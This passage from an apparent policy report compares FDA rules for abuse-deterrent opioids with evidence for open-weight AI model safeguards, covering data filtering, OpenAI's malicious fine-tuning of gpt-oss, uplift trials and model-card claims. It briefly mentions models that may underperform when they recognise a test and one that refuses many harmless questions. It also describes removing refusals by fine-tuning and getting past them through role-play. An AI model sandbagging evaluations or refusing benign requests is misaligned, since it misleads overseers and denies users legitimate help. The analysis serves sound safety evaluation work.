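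For filtering, the biggest difference between biological models and language models is probably the supply of data. Public databases hold viral sequences in almost the form a biological model needs. For a language model, an attacker has to find hazardous text and know enough to judge whether it is correct. Biological models may also infer some of what was filtered out from the permitted data, because viruses share many patterns with one another and with other organisms. A specific laboratory finding is harder to work out from unrelated text. But Evo 2 carried little over from one genus to another, and the protein models' losses were mostly confined to the virus families that the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues see this as an argument for controlling access to the most dangerous sequences, in addition to filtering.

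So far, filtering seems to protect larger models better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of language models became more effective as the models grew. In the protein study, the largest model was 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter one and needed at least 30 times as much computing to recover. It is less clear whether an attacker must also repeat a larger share of the original training, since that share grew with size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's language models.

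These trends may not hold for the largest open-weight models, so they need to be tested there. Rathi and Radford warn that the pattern could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### What a developer could write

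None of this evidence supports a general statement that a filtered model resists misuse. It does support narrower ones, for a developer whose own model had produced the same results:

| Evidence | Wording it would support |
|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, language models | We removed text on hazardous biology before training. In our tests, the model withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the later defences we compared. It can still use hazardous information that a user supplies. |
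| Chen and colleagues, language models | Before any tampering, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a test of weapons-related capabilities. |
| Brixi and colleagues, Evo 2 as released | The released model performs poorly on viruses that infect humans. Further training may change this. |
| Black and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, Evo 2 after tampering | Fine-tuning on viral genomes restores some of the abilities we tried to remove. |
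| Maiwald and colleagues, protein models | Filtering lowers average performance on viral proteins, by amounts that vary between virus families, and has little effect on other proteins. Someone with the missing sequences and a small budget can reverse it. |

Public statements have gone further than the papers. In its announcement of Evo 2, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the Arc Institute wrote that the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about the excluded pathogens. That fits the scientists' tests of the released model but omits their paper's warning about further training. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered language model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper reports "substantial resistance" up to a stated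 amount of fine-tuning, which it says is not very large.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, is closer to the evidence. It describes filtering in biological models as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them. The value of that delay depends partly on what an attacker would have at the end of it, which we can't determine from a model's score on viral proteins or multiple-choice questions.

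## Measuring what a tamperer gains

Category 1 studies and model tests such as TamperBench mostly record whether the protection fails and how much work it takes to defeat it. To judge the harm, researchers also need to compare what the tamperer gets with what an unprotected product would have given them. A crushed pill may still release the opioid too slowly to give much of a rush, and a model trained to stop refusing may give answers no more useful than search engine results.

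To measure what a tamperer gains, FDA first tests drug levels in the blood and then has drug users rate the drug. The closest equivalents for AI models are OpenAI's 2025 attack on its own open-weight model and a few trials in which people attempt biology or hacking tasks with and without AI.

### How much drug reaches the blood, and how fast

In a Category 2 study, volunteers take both the protected pill and the comparator. FDA asks for the peak concentration of the drug in their blood, the time to reach that peak, and the exposure in early periods such as the first half hour. The early figures matter because drugs that act quickly tend to have more potential for abuse.

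Healthy volunteers can take part if they also take naltrexone, which blocks the opioid's effects. Studies of snorting should recruit only people who have snorted opioids before. If manipulating an extended-release pill does not change the drug's blood profile when people swallow or snort it, the company may not need liking studies for those routes.

Measures of what a tamperer gains can give conflicting results, as they did for MNK-812, a fast-acting oxycodone tablet from SpecGx. The tablet contains gelling agents and ingredients that may irritate the nose. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, FDA (2018) reported that people who snorted the crushed tablet reached almost the same peak concentration as people who snorted ordinary oxycodone (55.0 against 55.7 nanograms per millilitre), but their exposure over the first hour was a third lower. Blood levels alone could not show whether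 users would care about the difference.

### How a liking study works

In Category 3 studies, researchers put that question to recreational opioid users who have experience with the route under study and are generally not dependent on opioids. Participants must first show that they can tell the drug from a placebo, because those who can't would only add noise to the results. They rate their liking on a scale from 0 (strong disliking) to 100 (strong liking), with 50 as neutral. To enter the main part of the MNK-812 study, a person had to rate the opioid at 65 or more and the placebo between 40 and 60, with at least 15 points between them.

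Each person then takes every treatment in random order, with a break between sessions, and neither they nor the staff know which is which. This design, called a blinded crossover trial, lets researchers compare each person's ratings across treatments. In the MNK-812 study, people swallowed one preparation and snorted another at every session. At least one of the two was always a placebo, so the route didn't reveal which treatment they were getting. Thirty-eight people completed the study. The main measure is peak liking, the highest rating a person gives in the hours after a dose.

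### The margin

Let μC be the average peak liking for the comparator, μT for the tampered version of the protected product, and μP for placebo. The study has to pass two tests. The first checks that the study can detect liking at all:

**μC − μP > a margin of at least 15**

If people barely prefer the comparator to a placebo, there is no liking for the protection to reduce. The second test is about deterrence:

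**μC − μT > d × (μC − 50)**

Since 50 is neutral, μC − 50 is the liking that the comparator produces, and d is the share of that liking that the protection must remove. The company chooses d, between 0 and 1, and writes it into the protocol before the study. FDA gives no standard value. It regards the size of a clinically meaningful difference as an open research question and decides case by case.

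In a hypothetical study, μC = 85, μT = 65, μP = 52 and d = 0.3. The comparator scores 33 points above placebo, so the study is valid. The deterrence margin is 0.3 × (85 − 50) = 10.5 points, and the observed difference between the comparator and the test product is 20 points, nearly twice the margin. The protection removed 20 of the comparator's 35 points of liking above the neutral score of 50, or 57%.

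That is still not enough, because an average from a few dozen people can be high by chance. FDA sets the significance level at 2.5%, so a product whose true effect only equals the margin should pass no more than one time in forty. Roughly, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie above 10.5. If the average difference is 20 points, an interval from 12 to 28 would pass, but one from 6 to 34 would fail because the true difference could plausibly be as small as 6. A small or noisy study therefore makes the company's claim harder to prove.

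MNK-812 failed in this way. The table gives average peak ratings out of 100.

| Question | Ordinary oxycodone, snorted | MNK-812, snorted | MNK-812, swallowed whole | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like the effect now? | 82.7 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Would you take it again? | 77.0 | 46.4 | 74.7 | 50.1 |
| How much did you like it overall? | 77.5 | 49.8 | 75.3 | 48.6 |

People who snorted MNK-812 liked it 5.3 points less than ordinary oxycodone, a difference significantly greater than zero (p = 0.0039). But even with d set at just 0.1, which makes the margin 3.3 points, the study could not show that the true difference exceeded the margin (p = 0.1409, against the 0.025 required). A headline saying that the tablet "significantly reduced drug liking" would therefore have been accurate but of little use to a doctor.

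The product did much better on the other two questions. Asked 12 and 24 hours later, people were on average slightly unwilling to snort it again. They also rated the difficulty of snorting it at 84 out of 100, compared with less than 12 for ordinary oxycodone. Perhaps the experience was unpleasant enough to put them off even though the high was nearly as good. FDA generally treats these questions as secondary, but the answers can determine whether it accepts a claim. People who took Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, by mouth showed the opposite pattern. They liked it less than the comparator but were not significantly less willing to take it again, and FDA concluded that the tablet could not be expected to reduce oral abuse.

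The column for swallowing shows that people who swallowed MNK-812 whole liked it about as much as they liked snorting ordinary oxycodone, so someone deterred from snorting MNK-812 could swallow it instead.

### Counting the people who are deterred

An average also doesn't show how the effect varies between subjects. Suppose the invented study had 40 subjects, who all rated the comparator at 85. Sixteen of them disliked the tampered product and rated it at 35, while the other 24 noticed no difference and rated it at 85. The average for the tampered product is again 65, and the confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 12 to 28. The product therefore passes the test of averages even though its deterrent had no effect on most subjects.

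FDA therefore recommends a second analysis based on each subject's percent reduction. If c is one person's peak liking for the comparator and t is their peak liking for the tampered product, the reduction is:

**(c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%**

Someone who rates the comparator at 90 and the tampered product at 60 has a reduction of 30/40, or 75%. If the ratings are 80 and 74, the reduction is 6/30, or 20%. The reduction counts as zero for anyone who didn't like the comparator, meaning they rated it 50 or less.

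The formula measures from 50 rather than from the person's own placebo rating, because using the placebo rating would inflate the reduction for people who liked the placebo. If two people gave each drug the same score as one another, the one who liked the placebo would appear to have a larger reduction than the one who felt nothing from it. Even after screening, about 10% of subjects rate the placebo above 65. FDA suggests that companies may need to mark down the results of such people.

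A responder is a subject whose reduction is at least d. In the responder analysis, the company tests whether more than half of the subjects are responders, again at the 2.5% level. With d at 0.3, only 16 of the 40 subjects in the invented study are responders, so the study fails the test. A company may instead test whether the median reduction exceeds d.

The choice of d can decide whether a drug passes a responder test, as it does for Embeda, a morphine capsule containing an opioid blocker. In one study, 32 people drank a solution of the crushed capsule and, on another occasion, ordinary morphine. About 72% had a reduction in liking of at least 30%, enough to pass with d at 0.3. Only 56% had a reduction of at least 50%. With so few subjects, 56% isn't reliably more than half, so the same data would fail with d at 0.5. If companies could choose d after seeing the results, many could find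 a value that passes.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch.

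They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

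In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people seldom write down) and lower on the other three internal tests. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. It scored below the expert baseline of 54% on spotting errors in laboratory protocols. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

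The hacking version of gpt-oss improved little. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues think the hacking version improved little because gpt-oss had few refusals to remove in this area and failed mostly due to weak general skills, such as poor time management.

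OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group decided even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model, but acknowledge that the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities available. How far such a comparison can justify a release is a question about marginal risk, which this report takes up again when it discusses users switching between products.

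The researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals with only mild adjustment of the training settings, so these results don't show that it resists tampering. The case for release assumes that other people can remove the refusals too. OpenAI's argument is like a drug company's argument that its tablet contains too little opioid to be worth crushing. That can be a good reason to sell the tablet, but it no longer applies once the tablet gets stronger. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods.

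The study also estimates the maximum harm only approximately, because its training sets were small, its tools were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven. The finding that rivals score at or near gpt-oss applies to gpt-oss as released, without a browser. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open-weight model in the biology tests, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals, which might have improved as much.

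OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the pretraining of gpt-oss. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology. The reduction was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and a developer who mentions "filtering" in a model card could mean either.

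### Who sets the threshold

FDA's margin test and OpenAI's comparison treat uncertainty in opposite ways. A drug company has to prove that a difference is larger than a stated margin, so noisy data make its case harder to prove. OpenAI wanted to show that its fine-tuned model was not much more capable than existing ones, and described some of the scores as "within noise" of each other, which is easier to say when the test is noisier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide. A stricter comparison would require the whole interval to fall below a maximum acceptable increase set in advance.

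METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR asked because the earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on errors in protocols, seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High.

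FDA's guidance doesn't supply a number either, but the company has to commit to one in a protocol that the agency can check against the results. METR could not make that check for gpt-oss, even though it worked under a nondisclosure agreement.

### From test scores to people

Most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study are harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but researchers still have to find out whether a person could use the answers. Human uplift trials test this by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do a task.

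The largest such trial in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters. Of these, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The result was surprising because, according to METR (2026), o3 was already outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025.

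AI may still have helped. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and got further through nearly all the steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models have also improved a great deal since August 2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

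The gains are much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as accurate; the paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of four tests, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Only ten people, who all knew which condition they were in, did the written tests, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

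The UK's AISI found an effect of similar size on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking with 157 people. AI made little statistically significant difference to whether they completed a whole attack. On the easiest of three attacks, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Half of those with AI met refusals, which slowed them down, so the trial may understate what a tamperer would gain by training the refusals away.

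Other trials are smaller. The table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. Unlike pills, recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it.

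### What a Category 3 trial for models would need

The published trials mostly measure how much AI helps people who already have the internet. To learn what a protection achieves, researchers would need to give one group a protected model that has been tampered with, a second group an unprotected model, and a third only the internet. These groups correspond to μT, μC and μP, in that order. None of the trials above has this design.

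A trial of a protected model would fail FDA's first test if people did no better with the unprotected model than with the internet alone, because the trial could not then show whether the protection takes anything away. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on the main outcome, so a study of a protected model using the same tasks would have been invalid.

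The choice of participants adds to the problem. Category 3 studies use experienced drug users who have shown that they can feel the drug's effect, while most uplift trials use novices, who may not know how to get good answers or recognise bad ones. Trials with more skilled participants, or with tasks that more people can finish, would be more sensitive, but they would answer a somewhat different question, since the usual worry is that AI will give novices abilities they lack.

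There is no established way to predict the rate of abuse in the community from even a well-run liking study, or to predict liking from blood levels. FDA's 2015 guidance lists both quantitative links among its research needs. The evidence on injection is even less direct, because crushed tablets may be unsafe to inject. Researchers studying Embeda instead injected volunteers with a solution of morphine and the blocker. The results pointed to deterrence, but FDA said it was unknown whether they could predict less injection of the real capsule until data from actual use became available.

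Uplift trials measure outcomes even further removed from the harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and tested each task separately, so even a large gain in their trial would not have shown that a novice could make a virus unaided.

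## What the label may say and what it is worth to the seller

A liking study can't predict how much people will abuse a pill once it is on sale, so FDA limits what a company may claim from one. A company with pre-launch evidence can write that its pill is "expected to" deter abuse by a particular route. It also needs post-launch evidence to write that the pill has reduced abuse. The wording is worth money because it can set a product apart from its rivals and sometimes keep them from making the same claim.

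### How FDA matches words to evidence

The company proposes the wording, and FDA decides whether the data support it. The agency's 2015 guidance gives sample text for four combinations of evidence:

| Evidence | What the studies found | Claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Nobody could crush and dissolve the tablet, or extract the opioid, in a volume small enough to inject | Expected to deter injection | People can still abuse it by mouth or nose |
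| Categories 1 and 2 | The tablet kept its slow release after crushing or dissolving | Expected to deter oral, nasal and intravenous abuse | People can still swallow it intact |
| Categories 2 and 3 | Crushing released an opioid blocker, and users liked the drug less | Expected to deter oral, nasal and intravenous abuse | Abuse by these routes is still possible |
| Premarket and postmarket data | Abuse in the community fell | The data "demonstrated a reduction in the abuse" of the product | People can still inject or snort it, and nothing deters them from swallowing it intact |

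A claim that an opioid deters injection may not require tests on human volunteers. If laboratory staff can't get the drug into a syringe, FDA may accept that as a reason to expect less injecting.

Even FDA's own sample text is easy to misread. The agency introduces its second example as support for claims about snorting and injection, but the suggested wording adds the oral route. FDA then warns that people can still abuse the intact product by mouth, so "oral" in the claim evidently means crushing the tablet before swallowing it. A doctor who missed that could think the tablet deters people from swallowing several intact pills, which it does nothing to prevent.

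For a label to claim that a product has reduced abuse, FDA expects results from some or all of the premarket categories, formal postmarket studies, and supporting information such as street prices. The sample text also attributes the fall in abuse to the formulation, so the company has to address other possible explanations.

The label should follow any claim based on premarket tests with a warning that laboratory and clinical data may not fully predict abuse once the product is on sale. FDA may also require a company to revise the label if people learn to defeat the protection.

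OxyContin's original label also contained a prediction, but it was based on a general theory about slow-release drugs. Under the 2015 guidance, a company has to test the particular tablet and name the routes of abuse it expects the tablet to deter.

The label should describe the Category 2 and 3 studies in detail, including the main liking results. FDA allows only a general account of Category 1, because a full one could give readers "a road map" for defeating the pill. In the sample text, the tablet resists "a variety of tools and solvents", with no list of either. GAO raised a similar concern about the crushing warning on OxyContin's original label. Because the description is vague, a doctor can't judge how hard the tablet is to defeat and has to rely on FDA having seen the full results.

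### What the 2013 decisions were worth to Purdue

On April 16, 2013, FDA let Purdue's reformulated OxyContin carry an abuse-deterrence claim on its label and ruled that the original tablet could no longer serve as the reference product for generics. *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*, an article in the drug-industry publication Pink Sheet, reported that Purdue had "dodged generic competition".

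A company seeking approval for a generic normally has to show that the drug matches a reference product. Once the original tablet was ruled out, companies could copy only the version that was harder to crush. Purdue would have benefited from that ruling even if no doctor had ever read the new label. OxyContin's sales were so large that keeping out copies of the old tablet was probably worth a great deal.

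The label was fairly cautious. Purdue could write that it expected the tablet to deter abuse, but not that abuse had fallen. FDA had reviewed premarket and postmarket data, but according to Pink Sheet, the label included only the laboratory and drug-liking studies. That fits FDA's view at the time that the early postmarket evidence was only suggestive.

The label also did not protect Purdue from better products. Pink Sheet pointed to brand-name rivals in development that might deter abuse more effectively. Weaker rivals face more difficulty, because FDA may refuse deterrence wording to a product that is easier to manipulate than an approved version of the same opioid. The first company to get a claim therefore sets a minimum for those that follow.

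### MorphaBond's exclusive claim

A company can also win a temporary monopoly on a claim. Until October 2, 2018, MorphaBond, an extended-release morphine tablet from Daiichi Sankyo, had exclusive rights to a label describing an expected reduction in snorting. *FDA's Approval of a New Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Raises Questions* (Brennan, 2017) describes how this affected Arymo ER, a competing morphine tablet from Egalet.

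In August 2016 FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 1 that Arymo's label should describe it as deterring snorting and injection. They voted 16 to 3 to include oral abuse as well. When FDA approved the tablet in January 2017, it allowed only the claim about injection.

MorphaBond's exclusivity kept the claim about snorting off Arymo's label. FDA didn't explain at the time why it had also left out oral abuse, but a possible reason is that people in the liking study who took Arymo by mouth were not significantly less willing to take it again. A doctor comparing the two labels could not have known that one claim was missing because the evidence was too weak and the other because of a competitor's legal rights.

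Both tablets could carry the injection claim. An FDA spokesman told Brennan that this claim rested on laboratory studies, and that only new clinical studies can qualify a product for three-year exclusivity. The rule rewards companies for running studies in people, which are harder and closer to actual abuse. But it also means that a label may omit a property the product has, even one that FDA's own advisers wanted doctors to know about.

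### How doctors might read "abuse-deterrent"

FDA approves the label, but companies also advertise. Pink Sheet's *When Is An Abuse-Deterrent Claim FDA Approved?* describes how FDA reported confusion in the market between approved claims and advertising for products that were merely intended to deter abuse. The potential for confusion was evident even when FDA's advisers met to review a Teva product.

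According to Pink Sheet's *Marketing Value Of Abuse-Deterrent Labeling Weighed At Vantrela Review*, advisers who reviewed Vantrela, Teva's extended-release hydrocodone, were concerned about "unintended consequences" of labelling opioids as abuse-deterrent. They wanted FDA to watch closely how companies promoted these drugs.

FDA's sample wording for "abuse-deterrent" opioids concerns what happens when people tamper with a pill. It does not support reading the term as "less addictive", which would be the most serious misunderstanding. A patient can become addicted to an opioid taken by mouth as prescribed. The reformulated OxyContin delivers about as much oxycodone as the original did, so making the tablet hard to crush does not protect patients who never crush it.

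The FDA recognised that text alone might not be enough. Its 2015 list of research needs included a simple graph or chart to show prescribers how much a product affects each route of abuse.

### What Thinking Machines Lab wrote about Inkling

The developer of an open-weight model writes its own claims. Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on July 30. It explained its reasoning the next day in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

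Thinking Machines Lab had tested the models in three ways. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages, including prompts with images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case capabilities, an approach it credits to OpenAI.

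The company judged that publishing Inkling's weights was "not likely to add material risk" beyond the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. It argues that even without refusals, Inkling would give people little that they couldn't get from those models. The company does not claim that Inkling resists tampering. It describes refusals as shallow and cites research showing how people can bypass or remove them.

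The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), released with the weights, used firmer wording. In it, the company concluded that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what was already available. The later account uses "not likely", which expresses a prediction more accurately. FDA distinguishes "expected to deter" from "demonstrated a reduction" for the same reason.

Thinking Machines Lab's model card gives no scores for its weapons and hacking tests, or for the versions of Inkling whose refusals the lab had suppressed. It also doesn't name the comparison models used in those tests or define "material". FDA, by contrast, sees a drug company's results and the margin the company chose beforehand. Publishing a score for the altered model would not reveal the attack methods, which there may be good reasons to keep out of a model card, as there are with Category 1 studies.

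The card does include scores for how the released model handles harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, all nine models in the comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test hardly separates them. The adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, shows much larger differences:

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (open) | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
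| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Inkling had the best adversarial score of the six open-weight models in the card. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it on StrongREJECT but did far worse on FORTRESS, so a developer who published only the StrongREJECT score could make a weak safeguard look strong. Claude Fable 5 did best against adversarial requests but poorly on benign ones, which suggests it refused many harmless questions.

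These figures describe the models before anyone alters them. Every model in TamperBench failed to resist at least one attack, and Inkling's high refusal score is no reason to think it would have done better.

In the most useful part of the card, Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. It advises developers to add outside filters instead of relying on refusals alone, though filters don't stop someone who runs the model without them. This caveat resembles FDA's requirement to name the routes of abuse that remain open, but it covers only prompting. The card doesn't warn that fine-tuning can remove the refusals, although the company had suppressed them itself for its tests.

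The safety text in the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is almost word for word the same as the larger model's, even though the smaller model scored 71.6% on adversarial FORTRESS, below several open-weight rivals. The same general conclusion may hold for both models, but a reader of the text alone would not learn that one resists adversarial requests less well than the other.

For its next model, the company changed the order and planned to complete outside safety testing before publishing the weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on November 5, announced that the model was available through the company's own service and that the weights would follow the next week. This is closer to the drug procedure, in which testing comes before the irreversible step. Still, the company named a release week before the testers had finished, so it evidently expected to pass.

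There was no published standard for passing. In July Thinking Machines Lab had described its approach as a high-level framework and left open what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next. It said it would publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping.

### The kinds of claim developers make

Statements about misuse of open-weight models can mean quite different things. The table sorts the main types, with examples from Inkling and models discussed earlier.

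| What the developer states | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The refusal scores for Inkling | Whether refusals survive fine-tuning |
| The model lacks the knowledge | The Arc Institute's announcement of Evo 2 | Whether further training restores it |
| The model stays below a danger threshold after tampering | OpenAI's study of gpt-oss | Where the threshold lies, and whether a better attack would cross it |
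| The model adds little to what is already available | Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion about Inkling | Which models it was compared with, and how much counts as little |
| Nothing about tampering tests | Nine of the ten popular 2025 models that Casper and colleagues examined | Whether the developer ran any |

A developer can make several of these claims at once. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss against OpenAI's danger threshold and also compared it with other open-weight models. Keeping the claims separate helps because evidence for one may not support another. Refusal scores, for example, don't measure what the model knows.

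Thinking Machines Lab does not claim that Inkling lacks dangerous knowledge. According to the model card, its data curation "may include" filtering for safety, among other purposes, which leaves unclear whether the company removed any hazardous material. That would not support even the narrow wording that the *Deep Ignorance* results could justify. In its July account, the company calls the removal of specialised dangerous capabilities an active research question and warns that a capable model might infer what the developer had filtered out.

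The claim that a model adds little risk depends on what the model is compared with, as FDA's claims do. A better deterrent on the market raises the standard for the next pill, which has to match it, but a more capable open-weight model lowers the standard for the next release. The next developer can compare its own model with that one, so the same claim can justify releasing something more dangerous than before.

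None of the examples in the table is a claim that misuse fell after release. At best they match FDA's "expected to" wording, and some are weaker because the developer does not name the route of misuse it expects to limit.

### What an AI developer gains

FDA's decisions protected Purdue from generic copies of its old tablet. A model developer benefits less directly, by gaining a public justification for releasing the weights. That justification can matter a good deal if the developer's business depends on the release.

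Thinking Machines Lab is such a company. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it is currently focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. In its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), the company said it was releasing the weights "so that people can make it their own", and it offers the model for fine-tuning on its platform, Tinker. The blogger Simon Willison quotes its admission that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today", but a good base for customisation.

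A developer that makes money from an open-weight model has a reason to call it safe to release openly, but less reason to make it hard to alter. FDA wants conventional opioids to remain available for patients who need to crush or dissolve their medicine, such as some people in hospice care, but most other patients can take a crush-resistant tablet without noticing the difference. People who want to alter an open-weight model, by contrast, are among its main customers. A defence that also hindered harmless fine-tuning would cost the developer sales.

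Publishing a safety assessment also has a political benefit. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to govern the technology. The assessment lets it make that argument while acknowledging the risk of misuse. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) also offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant, including for work on making models safer to release openly. The grants could produce better evidence, and they bring researchers to the company's platform.

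Other selling points may matter more to customers. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it led with coding performance, speed, cost and the control that open weights give customers. It said an average task cost $1.41, about 10% less than with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese rival in its comparison. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had also asked Amazon for an open-weight model from a US provider.

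Model developers have no equivalent of MorphaBond's exclusivity. A company that pays for thorough tampering tests can't stop a rival from making the same claim after a few cheap ones. Publishing detailed results also gives critics something to check, as the TAR team found, and a developer can avoid that scrutiny by publishing nothing. Unless customers or governments ask for the evidence, developers gain little commercially from producing it.

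## Finding out whether abuse fell after release

FDA requires postmarket studies of every opioid whose label claims abuse deterrence, although drug companies may also gain little from studying abuse after release. These Category 4 studies test whether addiction, overdose and death fell, as well as abuse. For OxyContin, the results took ten years and were favourable on only one of three questions. There is no established way to run such a study for an open-weight model, although some of the raw counts exist.

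### What Category 4 demands

A formal Category 4 study starts from a stated hypothesis and covers the whole country or several large, representative regions. FDA wants several such studies from different data sources, because each source shows only part of the problem. At least one should cover people at high risk, such as known drug abusers, and the others should include a broader population. Street prices and police reports of diverted pills can support these studies but can't replace them.

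The company has to measure total abuse and abuse by each route. A fall in snorting is no gain if the same people start injecting, as happened with Opana ER, another reformulated painkiller.

It also needs a baseline measure of how much people abused the drug before it had a deterrent, and comparators chosen before data collection begins. For a reformulated pill, the main comparators are the old version and any unprotected versions still on sale. Other opioids show the wider trend. If abuse of all these drugs falls together, the likely cause is something other than the new pill, such as a change in policing.

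The underlying question, according to FDA's *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017), is whether the risk of abuse is lower than it would have been without the protected product. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers have to use the comparators to estimate that risk.

The result can also depend on whether researchers measure abuse per person or per tablet dispensed. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people entering treatment report abusing a drug before its reformulation, and 350 of 10,000 do afterwards. The rate per person has fallen by 30%, but if pharmacies also dispensed 30% fewer tablets, the rate per tablet has not changed. FDA asks for both figures. The rate per tablet accounts for changes in supply, but it can hide a real benefit if sales fell because people who wanted to crush the tablets stopped seeking them out.

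As with the premarket tests, FDA sets no minimum effect, and it acknowledged in its 2015 guidance that researchers had not yet established the best data sources and methods for these studies.

### The four OxyContin studies

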